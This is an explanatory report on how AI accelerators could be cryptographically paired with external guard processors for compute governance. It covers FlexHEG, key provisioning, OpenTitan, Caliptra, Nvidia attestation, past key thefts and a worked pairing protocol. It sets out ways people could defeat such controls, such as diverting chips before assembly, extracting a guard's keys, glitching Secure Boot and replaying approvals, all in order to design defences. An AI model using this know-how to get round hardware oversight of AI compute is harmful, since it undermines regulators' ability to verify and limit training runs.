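# How AI Accelerators and External Guard Processors Get Their Keys and Are Paired

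## Why does an accelerator need keys in common with an external guard processor?

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs the arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers of frontier models use thousands of accelerators at a time, and very few companies design or manufacture them, so several proposals for governing AI focus on these chips. Some would add a second, much simpler chip, called a guard processor or guard, to the accelerator's data links to check or control the traffic. A developer could use the guard to prove to a rival government that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, or a regulator could use it to block a run that exceeded the limit.

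The guard is useful only if the accelerator cannot run without it. Cryptographic keys can tie the two chips together, but then someone has to create and hold those keys, and decide what happens to them when a chip fails or changes owners.

### The guard's place in the server

The most detailed proposal of this kind is FlexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). A tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip, all of its memory and a guard, called a guarantee processor. One guard could also manage several chips in a shared enclosure. If someone tries to break in, a detection system wipes the secrets on the AI chip and the guard. It could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses, which are memory bits that can be written only once.

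*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the wiring of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. This wiring gives an idea of where a guard would have to go. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, links all 72 through switches elsewhere in the rack. Network interface controllers (NICs) carry data to other racks over optical cable. For the older H100 accelerator, the paper gives data rates of about 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the standard server connection that leads to the wider network.

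Their preferred design puts a component called an interlock on the main data path. Data and instructions can reach the accelerator only through it, so the guard can read them or hold them back, and it can encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. The guard's designers can treat the accelerator as a black box, with less need to understand or trust its internals.

Petrie and Aarne recommend trying the guard in the NIC first, partly because an operator can replace the NIC with another maker's part, as Amazon is doing in its NVL72 systems. But a guard there would miss a lot. The systems integrator WWT notes that in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks, the NVLink traffic between GPUs never crosses the BlueField-4, Nvidia's programmable network processor. The guard could try to read the accelerator's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might be able to fake those readings.

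### A separate chip and the diversion problem

Designers could also build the guard into the accelerator. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread through the accelerator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

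In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (interim report, August 2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues chose a separate chip instead, mainly because it is easier to audit. Accelerator designs are trade secrets, so a government that can't inspect Nvidia's design process or supply chain has little reason to believe Nvidia's claims about a guard built into an accelerator. If the guard were a separate chip with a published, open-source design, the government could check randomly chosen units against that design. A separate guard also disrupts the accelerator's design less and can be reused with other accelerators.

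The interim report concedes a "major potential downside", which is that someone could obtain unrestricted accelerators by intercepting or tampering with the supply chain. A footnote makes an exception for an accelerator that is "cryptographically paired so that it cannot operate without a particular secure processor". Petrie and colleagues leave open how to pair the components securely if they remain separate chips, which is question vii on their list of future research.

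An accelerator leaves the chip factory as a bare part, and someone mounts it on a board beside its guard later. Anyone who steals it in between has a fully working accelerator with no guard. The enclosure can't prevent this because nobody has sealed it yet. Petrie and Aarne point out that a built-in guard would make this kind of theft harder, since the factory prints both circuits from the same mask. They add that a retrofitted guard may be easier to decouple from its accelerator later on, and that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. Pairing would therefore matter both before assembly and after someone breaks into the enclosure.

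Vucense's *Supermicro $2.5B NVIDIA Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that a US indictment unsealed in March 2026 accuses a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Pairing does not stop a whole server from crossing a border, but it would keep the guard, and any license or location rule it enforces, attached to the accelerators inside.

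A paired accelerator that inspectors miss would be useless without its guard, provided the chipmaker had built in a check for the guard. The interim report suggests random inspections along the supply chain, but if governments relied on inspections alone, inspectors would have to account for every accelerator from the factory onward, because any they missed would work without a guard.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

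Suppose an accelerator, A, needs to check that the chip at the other end of its link is the guard, G. The simplest tool is a symmetric key, a single secret that both chips hold and use to both encrypt and decrypt. A sends a random number, G sends it back encrypted, and A decrypts the reply and checks that it matches the number it sent. This is fast, but A and G must first obtain the same secret, and anyone who extracts it from either chip can impersonate the other.

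Public-key cryptography avoids the shared secret. G has a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a public key, which anyone may see. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used system, let G's public key be the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key the number 7. The check then runs as follows:

1. A sends a random challenge, say 4.
2. G raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16.
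3. A raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, its own challenge.

The 16 is a signature that requires the private 7 to produce but only the public numbers to check. A picks a new challenge each time so that an impostor can't pass by replaying an old answer. The toy key is insecure because anyone can split 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the 7. Real RSA keys typically use numbers more than 600 digits long.

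So far A has evidence only that the other chip holds the private key matching the public key 33 and 3. A smuggler could program a chip with such a key in an afternoon, so A also needs a certificate, a short file that assigns this public key to guard G. A certificate authority signs the file, and A has stored that authority's own public key since manufacture. Attestation also lets A reject a genuine guard with altered firmware (built-in software), because G signs A's challenge together with a fingerprint of the firmware it is running.

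After these checks, the two chips agree on a fresh symmetric key for the traffic itself, because public-key arithmetic is far too slow for hundreds of gigabytes per second. A governed server therefore depends on different kinds of secrets, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

| Secret | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key and identity key | Each device holds its own | The life of the device | Impersonate that device |
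| Link key | The devices that share a link | A session | Read or forge the traffic on that link |
| Authority's signing key | A chipmaker, certificate authority or governance body, outside the server | Years | Certify false guards, or approve pairings and rule changes on many devices |

A device's root key is the long-lived secret behind its other keys, and its identity key is the private key it uses to sign as itself.

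FlexHEG uses every one of these, though mostly for purposes other than pairing. The guard signs its claims about a workload with the private key that the enclosure wipes after tampering. Outside parties sign the guard's firmware updates, and the guard can require signatures from at least k of n named parties before it installs one. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for the links, each guard generates a random link key, encrypts it with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them. The recipients decrypt it and load it into their encryption hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating all NVLink traffic this way would take around 3 percent of an H100's computing power, and that doing so for all memory traffic would take about 11 percent.

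This protocol gives keys to the guards but not to the accelerators behind them. A stolen accelerator could not read a governed cluster's traffic, but the protocol would not stop a few thousand stolen accelerators from forming their own cluster with ordinary unencrypted links.

### Why the accelerator must check the guard

One good reason for the guard to authenticate the accelerator is that an operator might otherwise attach a cheap decoy to the guard and run the real accelerator elsewhere. The guard would then sign accurate statements about the decoy. But this check does not prevent diversion, because someone could leave the guard in a warehouse and move the accelerator to another country, where the guard could not control it.

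The accelerator itself must enforce the block. When it powers up, it must stay inactive until the chip on its link has answered a fresh challenge and matched the pairing record, the stored data that identifies the partner it may accept. A single check at start-up would not be enough, because an attacker could let a genuine guard answer the challenge and then move the cable to an ungoverned machine. If the accelerator accepts only traffic protected by a link key from the challenge exchange, it will reject whatever the ungoverned machine sends.

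This requirement removes part of the interlock's appeal, because pairing relies on the accelerator's own circuits or firmware to refuse to run, whereas a guard on the data path can treat the accelerator as a black box. A third party can build a replacement NIC without Nvidia's permission, but it cannot add a pairing check to a finished Nvidia chip. Even a check in firmware would need the manufacturer's signature, because accelerators with Secure Boot won't run firmware without it. Petrie and Aarne also describe a common attack on Secure Boot, in which the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage during the signature check so that a bad signature passes. A pairing check in firmware would be open to the same kind of attack.

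### Prototypes and commercial products

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown or put on sale an AI accelerator that will not run without an external governance guard.

Early expectations were higher. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo that accompanied the first proposals, forecast "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 if a consolidated effort got under way, though it put the security of the assembly chain out of scope. The interim report mentioned work on a proof of concept, built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, that would not meet all of the security requirements. *Can hardware save us from software*, a LessWrong post, reports that an early prototype was demonstrated in November 2024 and that about $4 million in funding came that month, but that no FlexHEG projects were active at the time of writing.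 The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in April 2025 measures the accelerator's power consumption from outside and is not on the data path, so it does not address the pairing problem.

Later assessments are no more encouraging. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still calls FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". Ansari (April 2026) rates on-chip metering, the category that includes FlexHEG guards, as plausible but lacking working prototypes. That rating relies on earlier literature and would miss unpublished work. Ansari also notes that no one has yet published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a guard.

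The closest recent design does not use pairing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway at the boundary of a data center that records fingerprints of all traffic in and out. Passive optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so no single processor has to be trusted by both. The team has not yet built a demonstration device, which they expect would take a small team a few months. The design also assumes that the accelerators are inside a monitored building. It does not cover undeclared hardware elsewhere, which would include a diverted accelerator.

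Commercial link encryption has moved much faster. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues could not say whether encrypting all traffic between accelerators would be prohibitively expensive, and the H100 encrypted only its PCIe traffic. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink fabric, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA (2026) also advertises that its BlueField-4 processor can enforce network and file access rules at up to 800 gigabits per second, roughly the speed Petrie and Aarne wanted from a guard in the NIC.

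These products protect the customer's data and models from outsiders but do not restrict what the customer does. According to Petrie and Aarne, the secure computing environments behind such products make workload records harder to falsify, but the developer can still run other software without any guarantees. The same limit applies to a standard from the company OPAQUE that locks model weights to approved hardware. It could keep a protected model off a diverted accelerator, but the accelerator would still run any other model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips.

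## Where does each device's root key come from?

A factory makes every accelerator of a given model from the same masks, so the chips have an identical design. Each chip needs a root key that no other chip has before it can recognize its own guard. A machine in the factory can generate this key and load it into the chip, the chip can generate the key itself, or the chip can rebuild the key each time it starts from tiny accidental differences in its transistors.

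Where a chip's root key comes from determines who could impersonate the chip later. Nobody appears to have published a provisioning process for a paired accelerator and guard, so most of the evidence comes from security chips, network cards, smart cards and programmable chips.

### Three origins compared

*A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) lists the usual steps for giving a device its identity. A random number generator makes a private key, an algorithm computes the matching public key, a certificate authority signs the public key, and the factory stores the certificate in the chip. Injection and on-chip generation both follow these steps but differ in where the random number generator is.

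With injection, a hardware security module (HSM) on the factory floor generates the secret. An HSM is a tamper-resistant machine that can use keys without revealing them. It encrypts the new secret for one chip, which decrypts it and writes it into its fuses. The chip doesn't need its own random number generator, but the secret has existed outside the chip, and nobody can prove afterwards that the factory kept no copy. *TNIC* (2025), a design for a trusted network card, relies on a secret key that the manufacturer burns into each card. It assumes that the manufacturer, the system designer and the vendor of the card's circuitry all trust each other, an assumption that rival governments sharing a guard could not make.

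With on-chip generation, a circuit on the chip samples electrical noise and turns it into a secret. The chip writes the secret into its own fuses and exports only the public key, so the factory never has a copy that could leak.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives the secret from random manufacturing variations in the chip. One common type uses memory cells that settle to 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Small mismatches between transistors determine which way each cell settles, so the pattern differs between chips but mostly repeats on the same chip. A few cells flip from one start to the next, and a key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip also needs error correction.

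Suppose one bit of the key is 1, and three memory cells read 010 in the factory. The chip repeats the key bit three times to get 111, then stores helper data, 101, which marks where 111 differs from the cells. Years later one cell flips, and the cells read 011. The chip inverts the bits that the helper data marks, gets 110, and takes the majority, 1.

Someone who reads only the helper data knows that the cells read either 010 or 101 in the factory, but not which. But if cells on these chips are more likely to read 0 than 1, 010 is the better guess, and the helper data reveals part of the key. Real designs use longer codes and far more cells.

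| | Injected by a factory HSM | Generated on the chip | Rebuilt from a PUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the secret | The HSM and the chip | The chip | The chip |
| What the chip stores | The secret | The secret | Helper data only |
| What the test line must do | Authenticate the chip, deliver the secret, sign a certificate | Start the generator, authenticate the exported public key, sign a certificate | Record helper data, reject unstable chips, then authenticate and sign |
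| How it fails | Someone keeps or steals a copy, or loads one secret into several chips | A flawed generator makes keys that outsiders can work out | Age or heat causes more errors than the code can correct, or biased cells leak the key |

Wherever a chip's root key comes from, the factory must determine whether the chip is genuine before certifying it. A counterfeit guard can generate a good secret of its own, and if the factory certifies that guard, an accelerator will accept it and run without any real control.

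### OpenTitan's production line

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. Its *Device Provisioning*, a working specification with some details still undecided, covers both injecting keys and generating them on the chip. It assumes that neither the foundry that makes the silicon nor the contractor that packages and tests it can keep secrets. A 2011 patent application, published in 2013 as *System and Method for Providing Hardware-Based Security*, had already raised this concern, arguing that chip companies have little reason to trust overseas contract factories with keys.

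Four pieces of equipment take part. The tester is an ordinary machine that connects to the chip's pins. The provisioning appliance is a local server with an HSM attached, and it is the only equipment on the factory floor, apart from the chip itself, that OpenTitan trusts with secrets. A provisioning service in the cloud authenticates the appliances and supplies them with data. A registry, also in the cloud, holds the finished certificates. In the on-chip version, the process runs as follows:

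1. At wafer test, the tester writes an identifier and a set of unlock tokens, which work like passwords, into each chip. It then locks the chip for transport. These tokens reach the chip unencrypted.
2. The chips go to a second site for packaging and final test. The provisioning service authenticates the appliance there and sends it, in encrypted form, the chips' identifiers and the secrets it needs to sign certificates.
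3. The tester reads a chip's identifier, gets the matching tokens from the appliance and unlocks the chip. It then loads the provisioning software. The chip runs this software only if the signature matches a public key in its permanent memory.
4. The chip generates its secrets from its own noise source, writes them into fuses and flash memory, and locks the fuses.
5. The chip sends out its public identity key and its identifier, with a tag computed from an authentication key that only the chip and the appliance should know.
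6. The appliance checks the tag, signs a certificate and returns it with a tag of its own. The chip checks that tag and stores the certificate.
7. The tester loads the factory firmware, and the chip restarts and derives its identity key.
8. The appliance sends the certificate to the registry, where buyers can look it up. The chip's maker can also publish a list of revoked certificates there.

In the injection version, the chip makes a temporary key pair and sends the public half to the appliance with a tag. The appliance generates the chip's secrets and encrypts them so that only this chip can read them. The tester passes the encrypted package to the chip, which confirms that it came from an approved sender, installs the contents, and then erases the temporary key. The test contractor therefore has no access to the secrets in either version, but the appliance has access to them in the injection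 version.

The authentication key in step 5 is the appliance's only evidence that it is dealing with a real OpenTitan chip, because the chip has no certified identity yet. OpenTitan has not published the details of this authentication, and it assumes that the foundry does not collude with the test contractor to defeat it. That assumption is weaker for accelerators, since TSMC both makes the H100's silicon and packages it with its memory.

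The HSM can stop a thief from copying the signing key, but someone who controls the equipment around it could still make it sign certificates for chips that should not have them. An auditor can use the registry to partly check for this by comparing the number of certificates with the number of good chips that left the line.

### Layered identities in Caliptra

Caliptra is a security block that chipmakers build into a larger chip, so it suits accelerators better than OpenTitan, which can be a separate chip. The CHIPS Alliance (2024) maintains the specification, and AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contribute to it. Caliptra's intended uses include data center GPUs, other accelerators and network cards. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter.

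Since version 2.0 (July 2025), Caliptra can generate its 512-bit root key from its own noise source. The chipmaker can also have an external HSM generate it, as in version 1.0. Either way, the fuses store the root key encrypted, and only the Caliptra hardware has the key to decrypt it.

Caliptra then builds its other keys with a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). At each stage of start-up, the chip combines its current secret with a fingerprint of the next piece of firmware:

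new secret = HMAC(current secret, fingerprint of next firmware)

The next piece of firmware receives the new secret but not the old one, and it cannot work out the old one because HMAC is a one-way function. *Mjolnir* (2026), a study of flaws in such security chips, describes three stages in Caliptra: permanent code, a small first piece of replaceable firmware, and the main firmware. These stages produce a chain of identity keys in which each key signs a certificate for the next.

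| Key | What the chip adds at this layer | What changes the key |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer identity | The root key alone | Nothing |
| Owner identity | Random bits written into fuses after delivery | Writing more random bits |
| First-firmware key | Fingerprint of the first firmware, plus the chip's security settings | A firmware update, or opening the chip for debugging |
| Main-firmware key | Fingerprint of the main firmware | A firmware update |

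If an attacker gets a guard to run altered main firmware, the firmware's fingerprint changes. This changes the last key in the chain, and that key's certificate shows the new fingerprint, so the altered guard can no longer sign as the approved version. But a legitimate update also changes the last key, so a pairing record that named that key would become invalid at every update.

The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a test line similar to OpenTitan's. The tester unlocks a blank chip, tests it, has the root key written, and gets a certificate request from the chip. An HSM checks and signs the request, and the tester moves the chip into its production state, which disables ordinary debug access. The chip records these states in fuses, so it cannot return to an earlier one.

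CHIPS Alliance warns that with Caliptra 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the HSM could submit a certificate request for their own key. Caliptra 2.0 lets the HSM detect this. The alliance also tells chipmakers to consider whether the equipment that injects root keys could leak a key or load the same one into several devices.

The owner identity is a defense against a root key stolen before delivery. The chip has room for 32 bytes of extra randomness, and the buyer is expected to have the device write some of it during installation. A thief who copied the root key at the factory can't derive the resulting owner identity. But the thief could use the stolen key to certify a false one, so the defense works only if the thief can't interfere with the installation. The buyer must record the owner identity over a channel the thief doesn't control. An Open Compute Project specification also allows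 an owner to issue its own certificate for a device's identity key when the device arrives.

These steps protect owners who want their devices to be genuine. The owner of a governed server might prefer a false guard, so an inspector or another outside party would have to witness the step, and the owner must not learn both the root key and the added randomness.

### Nvidia's published account

Nvidia's accelerators already have identity keys. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) used patents, talks, driver code and their own experiments to piece together how the H100 uses these keys. According to Nvidia's patents, a unique identity key is burned into each chip's fuses during manufacturing, and only SEC2, one of the GPU's security processors, can access it.

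A chain of five certificates connects an H100 to Nvidia. The first is Nvidia's root certificate, and the next two are for the GPU model and the provisioning authority. The provisioning authority signs the fourth, which belongs to the individual GPU. The GPU's identity key signs the fifth, which is for an attestation key that the chip derives from measurements of its firmware and security fuses. A customer's software replaces the root certificate it receives with its own trusted copy, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.

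The most important gap for pairing is where the identity key comes from. A key in the fuses could have come from an HSM or from the GPU's own noise source, and the patents' description of the fuses is not enough to tell which. A buyer who wanted to know could start with the certificate policies that Nvidia lists on its device identity service's site. It is also unclear which processor signs attestation reports. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 signs them, but a company presentation indicates a different security processor. Gu and colleagues see no risk to users in this discrepancy, because customers have to trust both processors anyway. But a government that wanted to check how an accelerator protects its pairing key would need to know which processor holds it. Gu and colleagues also could not find out how SEC2 gets its firmware.

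Nvidia has published more about its networking products. For one of its switch trays, NVIDIA (2026) describes a root authority, a second authority at headquarters, and a separate authority for each factory, which certifies the devices made there. The tray's private attestation key is stored in a separate security chip. Because each factory has its own authority, Nvidia could revoke a compromised factory's authority without revoking the others, but legitimate devices from that factory would also lose their valid certificates.

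These products matter because some of them sit where a guard might go. NVIDIA supports attestation in its NVLink6 switch chip and in several network cards. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the ConnectX-9 card gets its certificates. The factory installs the device's certificate in write-protected memory, and the card creates two more each time it starts. Customers can add their own certificate chains in other slots, so a governance body could in principle also certify the card. It could not do so for the external security chips that guard start-up in some NVIDIA systems, because NVIDIA allows only certificates that lead back to its own root on those chips.

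### Self-provisioning on an FPGA

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture, so it would be a natural choice for a prototype guard. Many FPGAs can reject any configuration that lacks the right signature, but a company must then keep the signing key safe for years. In *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware*, Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues (2019) designed a device that keeps the key itself. They assume that the manufacturer is honest when it sets up the device, but that thieves might later rob it or a government might coerce it. A guard shared between rivals would face the same threats.

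The device starts empty and runs a setup program once. The program generates a key pair, signs a single configuration with the private key, stores the private key in encrypted form and loads the public key into the start-up hardware. From then on the device accepts only configurations it has signed, so even its manufacturer can't replace them directly. The current configuration contains the rules for updates. In the team's example, the device signs an update only after verifying the developer's signature and a six-digit PIN from the user.

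The team built the prototype on a commercial Xilinx board. The programmable circuits could not reach the storage they needed, so the setup program ran on the board's ordinary processor, where the new keys were more exposed. The team relied on a trusted facility to make up for this exposure. The prototype therefore still requires trust in the factory during initial setup, but not afterward.

Coughlin and colleagues report timings for the device after setup but give no time for provisioning, the figure a factory would need. A remote attestation took 107.2 milliseconds on average over 1,000 trials. Protected programs loaded at 35 kilobytes per second, or about half a minute for a megabyte. A hashing program on a processor built from the FPGA's circuits ran about 20 times slower than on the board's normal processor, though a different program compiled directly into circuits ran up to three times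 faster than ordinary software. A tenth of a second is acceptable for a check at start-up, but a guard that handled live traffic between accelerators would need dedicated circuits.

### What happened to keys that makers kept or sent

Two thefts, neither involving AI chips, show the danger of leaving copies of device secrets outside the device. In February 2015, The Intercept reported that, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, British and American intelligence agencies had taken SIM card keys from Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards. A SIM card and its phone network share one symmetric key, so Gemalto had to send the network a copy of every key. The documents describe the agencies collecting keys in transit between Gemalto and its customers. With those keys, the agencies could decrypt recorded calls without help from the phone company.

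Gemalto concluded that an intrusion had probably occurred in 2010 and 2011, but said that the attackers had reached only its office networks, that it already used secure transfers in most cases, and that the attack could not have led to a massive theft of keys. Even by Gemalto's account, the weakness was in how the keys were delivered, and the chips in the cards worked as designed.

The security company RSA had a similar problem with SecurID, a small device that displays a new login code every minute. Each device computes its codes from a secret that the customer's server also holds, and RSA kept copies of these secrets. In March 2011 RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information related to SecurID. Three months later it confirmed that someone had used this information in an attack on the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, and it offered to replace customers' devices. The replacement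 program and related work cost RSA's parent company $66 million in one quarter. Former employees told Wired in 2021 that the stolen data included the secrets.

Both systems used symmetric keys, so a second copy had to exist somewhere. An accelerator and its guard can avoid this by identifying themselves with public-key signatures. Neither maker then has a good reason to keep a copy of its chip's private key, even as a backup. If a chip loses its identity key, its owner can replace the chip or ask for a new pairing, whereas a database of backup keys would put every chip in it at risk.

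A private key generated on the chip never has to leave it, but a flaw in on-chip generation can weaken the keys of many devices at once. In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon. Smart cards and security chips had used the library for years to generate RSA keys. It chose the secret prime numbers behind each key in too regular a way, so an attacker could compute a private key from the public key alone, even though the private key had never left the chip. The researchers estimated that doing this for a 2,048-bit key would cost no more than tens of thousands of dollars in rented computing.

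Estonia had to suspend the certificates of roughly 750,000 national identity cards until their holders could update them. The library had passed formal security certification, and the weak keys signed and decrypted normally, so a simple factory test would have found nothing wrong. But the researchers could quickly recognize an affected key from its public half. Once such a flaw is known, a certificate authority can screen every key before signing it.

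### Choosing for the accelerator and the guard

Different companies would probably make the accelerator and the guard, and neither should have to hold the other's secrets. On-chip generation suits both devices because their makers need to share only public keys and certificates. Elliptic-curve keys, which Caliptra already uses, also avoid the need to generate secret primes, the step that failed in ROCA.

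Because an accelerator's design is a trade secret, outsiders would have to take the chipmaker's word that the root key came from the chip's own noise source and that no copy exists. Adding fresh randomness when the chip and its guard are paired in front of witnesses would make any earlier copy less useful. A PUF would keep the root key out of the fuses, where someone with laboratory equipment might read it. But accelerators run hot for years, and a PUF whose output drifted too far would disable an expensive chip. Fuses are the more cautious choice until someone publishes reliability data for PUFs under those conditions. Injection makes sense mainly for an accelerator without a sound random number generator, and its buyers would then also have to trust the factory's HSM.

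The guard's open design makes on-chip generation much easier to check. Auditors can study the noise source and the key calculation, and search large batches of public keys for patterns. The guard also has to erase its private key when someone breaks into the enclosure, which is a reason not to use a PUF. Designers usually treat a PUF's helper data as public, so an attacker could copy it beforehand and restore it after the guard had wiped its own copy. Battery-backed memory, which Coughlin and colleagues used for their storage key, fits better because it loses its contents when the power is cut. However, a dead battery would also destroy the guard's identity, and the operator would need a new guard or a new pairing.

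## How does an accelerator come to accept one guard and no other?

An identity key lets a chip prove which chip it is. To determine which guard to accept, an accelerator also needs a binding rule and a pairing record to apply the rule to. The record can contain a secret shared with one guard, a fingerprint of one guard's public key, or the public key of an authority that certifies many guards. The choice among these matters most when someone steals a key or a guard breaks down.

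### Three binding rules

In shared-secret binding, the accelerator and its guard store the same random number, usually 256 bits long, and no other chip has it. When the server starts, each chip uses the number to answer the other's challenge, which takes little circuitry and no certificates. But the accelerator has to keep the number secret, and whoever put it into both chips may have kept a copy.

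Named-partner binding uses the identity keys that both chips already have. Each chip has a record containing a hash, or short fingerprint, of the other's public key. After the two chips exchange certificates, the accelerator hashes the guard's public key, compares the result with its record, and asks the guard for a signature. The records don't have to be secret, because reading the hash doesn't reveal the private key needed to sign. The accelerator only has to prevent changes to its record.

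With class binding, the accelerator stores a certificate authority's public key and accepts any guard that has a certificate from that authority. The class could be every approved guard in the world, or only the guards in one data center.

Suppose thieves divert 1,000 paired accelerators and spend months in a laboratory extracting the keys from one guard. Under shared-secret or named-partner binding, those keys unlock only the accelerators paired with that guard. Under class binding, the thieves can copy the keys into 1,000 cheap imitation guards and run all the stolen accelerators. The authority could revoke the guard's certificate, but the thieves would not deliver the revocation to the accelerators.

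| | Shared-secret binding | Named-partner binding | Class binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion, with no stolen keys | The accelerator won't run without its own guard | The accelerator won't run without its own guard | The accelerator runs with any certified guard, under that guard's rules |
| Theft of one guard's keys | Unlocks that guard's accelerators | Unlocks that guard's accelerators | Unlocks every accelerator in the class that hasn't received the revocation |
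| Repair | Someone puts a new secret into both chips | An authority approves a new hash | A technician plugs in another certified guard |
| Memory in the accelerator | 32 bytes, secret | 32 bytes, safe to read but not to change | 32 bytes, the same in every chip, plus a list of revoked guards |

The list of revoked guards could take up more room than everything else. A list of 10,000 entries at 16 bytes each would need 160 kilobytes, far more than chip designers normally provide in fuses.

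Shared-secret binding can use even less protected memory than the table shows. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* (version 1.4, May 2025) is an industry standard for how the chips inside a server authenticate each other. It describes a chip that derives a shared secret from its own fused secret and a public number, called a salt, that its partner sends at start-up, so the chip doesn't have to store a secret for each partner. An accelerator that used this method would still have to store the current salt, because if it accepted any salt, every guard it had ever worked with could start it.

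Apple uses versions of these rules in phones and laptops. According to Apple (2026), the factory gives each built-in fingerprint sensor a random key shared only with the Secure Enclave, the security processor that checks the fingerprints. For each session, the two use this key to protect an exchange of new random keys. A buyer may attach a separate keyboard with a fingerprint sensor to any recent Mac, so the keyboard and the Mac's Secure Enclave instead exchange public keys certified by Apple and store each other's identities. A Mac can pair with up to five such keyboards, each of which can pair with only one Mac at a time.

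The keyboard is the closer match for a guard, because neither device has to hold the other's secrets. It also combines two of the rules, since the Apple certificate determines which devices may pair and the stored identities determine which devices are paired. But Apple's designs do not test the hardest requirement, which is that an accelerator must not run at all without its guard. A phone with a broken fingerprint sensor still opens with a passcode. Apple's customers also want the pairing to work, while the owner of a governed server may want to defeat it.

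### A worked pairing

An accelerator can follow the keyboard's pattern by accepting only certified guards at first and then binding itself to one of them. The protocol below is an illustration built from standard parts, and no company appears to sell a product that uses it.

Accelerator A and guard G both begin unpaired. A's computing circuits are off, and it responds only to pairing messages. Its permanent memory holds the keys it needs to check a guard's certificates, along with the public key of the governance key authority, whose signature can approve a pairing. A also has a pairing counter made of fuses, which reads 0 because none of them has blown yet.

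1. A sends its certificates, its counter and a nonce, which is a random number that it uses only once.
2. G checks A's certificates. It replies with its own certificates, a nonce, a fingerprint of its firmware, and a signature over everything the two chips have sent so far.
3. A checks G's certificates and signature, then signs the same exchange. Each chip now has evidence that a genuine partner is on the link, but neither has written anything to its memory.
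4. G sends the authority a request that contains hashes of both public keys and the next counter value, 1. Both chips sign it. The server's ordinary management software can carry the request, because any change would make the signatures invalid.
5. The authority checks its register to make sure that neither chip is revoked or already paired. It then signs an approval for accelerator A, guard G and counter 1.
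6. G checks the approval, stores a provisional record with A's hash and the counter, and sends A a signed confirmation.
7. A checks the approval and the confirmation. It writes G's hash and counter 1 into its own record, then blows one fuse so that the counter reads 1.
8. A sends a signed receipt, and G makes its record final. Both chips then lock, which means that they reject any further pairing message without an approval for the next counter value.

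Each part of the approval prevents a different kind of misuse. A's hash stops the operator from using the approval on a second accelerator, and G's hash stops the operator from attaching another guard. The counter invalidates the approval once A has been paired with a new guard. Without the counter, an operator could save an old approval, wait until a repair replaced G, break into the discarded G and then pair A with it again. DMTF's companion standard for authorization might provide a ready-made format for this step. DMTF's *All Published Versions of DSP0289* (2025) dates the standard to December 8, 2025.

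The order of the writes matters if the power fails. If it fails after step 6, A is still unpaired and switched off, which is safe. If it fails between A's two writes in step 7, A has a record for counter 1 while its fuses still read 0. A then operates as unpaired and repeats step 7 with the same approval.

A also needs somewhere to keep the record. The most advanced chips usually have fuses but no rewritable permanent memory. A 32-byte hash takes 256 fuses, so a chip with room for ten pairings would need 2,560. A can use fewer fuses by storing the record in an ordinary flash chip on the board, with a tag computed from its root key. The operator can't forge the tag. The record also contains a counter that must match the fuses, and each new pairing uses one fuse. If the operator restores an older copy, its counter will no longer match. The operator can still erase the flash chip, but this only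 stops A from running.

The protocol would be simpler if A bound itself to the first certified guard it met, without the authority's approval. Frank Stajano and Ross Anderson proposed something close to this for small wireless devices in *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999). A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees that makes a sound. Similarly, a new device takes as its owner the first party to send it a secret key, and from then on it obeys only that owner. They suggested sending the key through physical contact so that nobody nearby could intercept it. The owner can later order the device to "die", which erases the key and lets the device accept a new owner.

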